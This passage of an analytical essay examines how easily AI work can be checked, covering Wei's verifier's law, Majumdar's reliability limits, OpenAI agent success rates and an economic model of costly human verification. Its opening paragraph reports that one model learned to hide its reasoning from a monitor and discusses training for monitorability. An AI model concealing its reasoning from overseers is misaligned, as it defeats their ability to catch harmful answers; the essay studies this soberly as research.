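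Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for how much it reveals about the model's own answer. This stage uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It made all three models it was tried on easier to monitor. Their reasoning had become less informative, and one had learned to hide its reasoning from a monitor. Reasoning that reveals more about the model's answer helps an overseer predict a harmful answer, but doesn't tell them whether a difficult piece of research is right.

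## Whether the classes are fixed and whether they predict AI progress

A task's class shows which check the task lacks, but not why the check is missing or whether someone could supply it. A better tool can move a task from one class to another. The proof assistant Lean, for example, checks proofs much more reliably than careful reading does. If tasks change class often, the classes are a poor guide to what AI will be able to do in a few years.

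### Why a check may be missing

Some AI safety researchers object to the phrase "hard-to-verify tasks" because the tasks may share nothing except the lack of an easy check. The same objection applies to the classes here. A check may cost too much, take too long, depend on disputed standards, or be impossible, and each problem needs a different remedy.

| Problem with the check | Example | What would help |
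|---|---|---|
| Cost | Reading a 940-page proof | More readers, or a cheaper method |
| Delay | Judging housing vouchers by the children's adult earnings | Waiting, or early measures that predict the result |
| Dispute | Deciding whether Kennedy handled the missile crisis well | Agreement on what counts as success |
| Impossibility | Showing by testing alone that a browser has no flaws | Proving a narrower claim |

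In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples of work that takes longer to check than to produce. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can quickly propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but testing whether it is healthy would take years. More money would speed up the fact-checking, because several people could share the work, but it would not shorten the diet study much. Developers will therefore probably automate tasks that are merely expensive to check sooner than tasks that stay slow to check regardless of spending.

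### Whether more information would settle the answer

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the information a model lacks could settle the answer. Let *X* be what the model receives and *Y* the output that the user wants. The highest reliability any model can reach is

*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees *X*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the part of that uncertainty that *X* removes. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely options.

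Suppose a user wants a list of files sorted by name or by date, in ascending or descending order. If the four possibilities are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits. The request "sort by date" removes one bit, so *R*\* is 1/2. A larger model would still have to guess the order, but it could remove the other bit by asking the user. Asking may not help if the request is to pick the more moving of two story endings, because readers can disagree without any of them being wrong.

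Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if the input is enough to determine the answer, as in arithmetic. A task is ideally verifiable if determining the answer takes more information, as when a medical diagnosis needs further tests. It is unverifiable if no amount of information would determine the answer, as in creative writing.

This scheme usefully separates disputed tasks from the rest, but it does not measure whether anyone can check an answer. Given an exact definition of a flaw, Firefox's code determines whether Firefox contains one, so the question is fully verifiable in Majumdar's sense, although nobody can confirm that it has none. The location of Assad's hidden weapons was ideally verifiable because some of his officials knew it, but inspectors could not use that knowledge while those officials kept quiet.

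Majumdar also looked for ceilings in benchmark results, treating a benchmark as saturated if its five best scores were close together. The saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks had saturated well below the maximum. This fits a permanent limit on writing, but judges who score the same text inconsistently could produce the same pattern.

### One experiment and 12 models

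A task can also look uncheckable because the models attempting it are too weak. In 2026 a researcher asked 12 language models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce the debate experiment with handwritten digits. A correct program has to train the judge and run the game between the two debaters. The researcher wrote 14 requirements, gave each model three attempts, and counted how many requirements each attempt met.

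GPT-3 got lost almost immediately, and GPT-4 built neither half correctly. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the hardest parts, much as Claude did with stubs during the Bun port. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote programs that looked mostly right but contained subtle errors. For example, a missing minus sign on the liar's turns made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, and GPT-5.6 succeeded all three times.

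Anyone who recorded only success or failure would have seen almost no change until GPT-5, and then a sudden jump. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier.

In 2023 the list would have been little use for training, because all the attempts were so far from correct that their results would hardly have differed. Once models began to write partly working programs, the same 14 requirements could separate better attempts from worse ones. A developer in 2023 might have concluded that nobody could check the task, when the problem was that the attempts were too poor.

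The result comes from a single task that people had already completed. The researcher could write the list of requirements because Irving and colleagues had published the experiment in 2018. Nobody can list the requirements for new research in advance, so stronger models alone would not supply this kind of check.

Better models may also be better checkers. Cunningham (2025) suggests that language models may be better at refereeing papers than at writing them. If so, checking would become easier relative to writing. He distinguishes properties that people can judge by examining the work itself, which are easy to check, from those that depend on the outside world. A model can help a referee judge whether an economics paper is clear, but finding out whether the policy it proposes works may still take years.

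Progress in AI can weaken checks too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which tests AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Whether a task can be checked therefore depends on who does the work, who checks it and what tools they have.

### The verifier's law

Wei makes a prediction from the link between checking and training, which he calls the verifier's law. The easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. By "easy to verify" he means five things:

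1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the solution's real quality.
5. The check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them.

One of Wei's examples is fitting 11 identical hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, has worked on problems like this. Every arrangement can be scored by the size of the larger hexagon it needs, so even a slight improvement gets a better score. Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

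In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy compares the arrival of AI with that of ordinary computers. In the 1980s, the best sign that a computer would take over a job was that somebody could specify exactly how to do it, as with bookkeeping. For AI, the best sign is that somebody can verify the result, because a system can then practise. This requires that it can start again, make many attempts easily and get an automatic reward for each. Housing policy doesn't meet these conditions, because a family can't repeat a childhood. Karpathy expects slower progress on tasks that nobody can verify, where it has to come from imitation or from skills that carry over from other tasks.

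Four of Wei's conditions describe a good completion check, and only the fifth resembles a progress check. He adds that a developer can turn pass-or-fail scores into a ranking by averaging them over many examples. This works when a model sometimes passes, but not on a problem it always fails.

Wei's main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But a benchmark that is hard to score rarely becomes popular, as he acknowledges, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) similarly warns that forecasts of AI progress tend to extend whichever trends are easiest to measure. Long software projects, for instance, often have vague goals that are hard to turn into a test, so benchmarks probably contain too few of them.

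The strong form of the law is also hard to refute, because if AI fails at a task that is easy to verify, a defender can reply that the task is unsolvable or that AI needs more time. The weaker claim, that AI tends to improve faster where checks are good, is easier to test and more plausible.

### Long tasks and the mathematics of 2026

Some people doubt that a good final check is enough to train a model on a task that takes months. A developer can train a model on a few hours of programming by running tests at the end. But if a task takes a team half a year, one final result gives very little information about so much work, and training may be almost as difficult as on a short task that nobody can check. On this view, long tasks will be hard to automate unless someone can also check the work along the way.

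Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the result. It then completes a 10-step task 90% of the time but a 500-step task only 0.7% of the time.

AI mathematics in 2026 is strong evidence that a progress check isn't always necessary. Nobody could tell how close the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was until it was finished. OpenAI has also announced progress on old unsolved problems in fields such as geometry and cryptography.

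But mathematicians have a check that most people with long projects lack. Lean can reject an invalid step immediately, so the model can retry the step before building on it. If each step still has a 0.99 probability of being valid, the model would need about 505 tries to get 500 valid steps, though those steps could all follow a plan that never produces a proof.

A developer can also train a model on shorter problems, as AlphaProof's did, and then use it on longer ones. If this raises the probability that each step is correct from 0.99 to 0.999, the chance of completing 500 steps without any corrections rises from 0.7% to 61%. This also helps with long tasks in other fields, but only if they require skills that a model can practise on short tasks with good checks.

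These successes don't show how often long attempts fail, since companies have little reason to announce failures. A person also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The argument about long tasks is wrong as a general rule, but it is still a good reason to expect slower progress on something like a new housing policy, where errors may stay hidden for years and people can dispute even the final result.

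### Monitoring training runs and writing serving code

OpenAI's figures on how its own researchers use AI agents allow a rough test of the law outside benchmarks. The figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results. From August to mid-October, agents working without human help succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

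In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) presents the gap as a weakness in core software engineering. Task length alone is unlikely to explain it. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a difference much smaller than the gap.

Checkability doesn't obviously explain the gap either. Engineers can test serving code by measuring its speed and comparing its output with an older version's. Monitoring is more like proofreading, because an agent can't show that it has missed nothing. If this is right, the law would predict a gap in the opposite direction.

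A defender of the law could reply that tests rarely imitate the traffic of millions of users, so faults in serving code may appear late, whereas a failing training run often shows up quickly in its measurements. Much also depends on what counts as monitoring. In Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks, it includes correcting a faulty run as well as noticing the fault, which is harder than noticing alone.

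OpenAI's method of counting successes could hide the effect of a weak check. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, the success charts in OpenAI's September report excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 tasks succeed, 16 fail and 24 are uncertain. Excluding the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 60/76, or 79%, but the true rate could be from 60% to 84%. Uncertain outcomes are probably most common where checks are weakest. OpenAI has since changed at least part of its method, so this may not apply to the November figures.

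Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the increase may not be due entirely to improved ability.

The researchers' choices complicate other comparisons too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents were rarely involved in high-level planning between January and August. This may be because it is hard to check whether a plan is good, or because researchers prefer to choose the direction themselves. A better test of the law would be to give agents tasks of equal length and difficulty and vary only how well somebody can check the result.

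### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Even if AI becomes good at tasks that nobody can easily check, somebody still has to decide whether to rely on the results. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's limited capacity to check AI's work will hold back the economy more than any shortage of intelligence. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work independently across many kinds of task.)

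Their model arranges tasks from *i* = 0, the easiest to automate, to *i* = 1, the hardest. Each task has a cost of automating it and a cost of checking the result:

cost of automating = *i* / *K*

cost of checking = *w* × *t*(*i*) / *S*

*K* combines computing power with reusable knowledge, and *w* is the wage. *t*(*i*) is the delay before the truth about a result is known, which may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for an investment in a new company. *S* is the checker's experience, which lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome.

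A firm automates a task if automation costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result if checking costs less than its checking budget, *B*. These two conditions divide tasks into four zones, which resemble the four classes but depend on what people can afford rather than on what is possible.

Suppose the results of harder tasks also take longer to appear, with *t*(*i*) = 2*i*, and that *w*, *B* and *S* all equal 1. People can then afford to check half of all tasks. If *K* starts at 0.4, AI can initially do 40% of tasks more cheaply than people can.

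| Zone | At the start | After *K* doubles | After experience also falls by a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial: AI is cheaper, and people can afford to check | 40% | 50% | 40% |
| Runaway risk: AI is cheaper, but people can't afford to check | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Human artisan: people are cheaper and can afford to check | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Pure tacit: people are cheaper but can't afford to check | 50% | 20% | 20% |

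Doubling *K* lets AI take over another 40% of tasks, but people can afford to check only a quarter of those. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI on the rest anyway, because a firm keeps the savings while other people bear part of the harm.

They expect experience to fall because beginners gain it by doing the routine work that AI takes over. In the model, experience (*S*) settles at the share of time people spend learning, on the job or in exercises, divided by the rate at which they lose experience. If people spend 60% of their time learning and lose 10% of their experience a year, *S* settles at 0.6/0.1 = 6. If automation cuts that share to 30%, *S* settles at 3, and every check costs twice as much.

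To make checking affordable again, Catalini and colleagues propose making firms liable for harm, which would raise *B*. Better records of what AI systems do would expose mistakes sooner and so reduce *t*, and simulated practice would raise *S*. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* quotes Catalini comparing unchecked work to "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes". His example of what can go wrong is the flash crash of 2010, when automated systems in financial markets failed in ways people did not fully understand at the time.

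### What the economic model assumes

The conclusion follows largely from how the two costs are defined. Computing power, *K*, appears in the cost of automating but not in the cost of checking, so in the basic model adding more of it never lowers the cost of checking. But it has lowered that cost in mathematics, where volunteers with computers certified 17 million lines of proof in about a day.

Once a program can carry out a check, such as a software test, Catalini and colleagues count that check as part of production rather than human verification. Human verification then covers only what machines can't yet measure, so it is scarce partly by definition. Finding out how much of the economy depends on it requires evidence from outside the model.

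Firms could also use AI to check AI. Catalini and colleagues call this a tempting shortcut because both systems may make the same mistakes, and their model includes a large penalty for shared errors. The example of five safety studies with the same weakness showed that the danger is real, but the size of the penalty is an assumption. If Cunningham is right that AI models are better referees than authors, the penalty may be smaller for work that a referee can judge from the text alone.

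The model also calculates the cost of delay as if the checker were paid a wage the whole time. Catalini and colleagues reason that whoever approves a result remains responsible until it is known whether the result was right. That reasoning fits an investor better than a housing department, which can wait fifteen years and then look up tax records at little cost. The model also treats each task as either affordable to check or not, although a firm can check a random sample of its AI's work.

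The evidence that AI makes work easier to produce is also stronger than the evidence that checking is in short supply. Murray repeats the paper's figure that AI coding tools went from solving 4.4% to 71.7% of a set of programming tasks in a year, but that figure doesn't measure the effort needed to check their code. More relevantly, Bodkin and colleagues found that people wrote fewer review comments per line as leading open-source AI projects grew. That could mean reviewers can't keep up, but it could also mean that the code needs fewer comments or that AI now does some of the reviewing.
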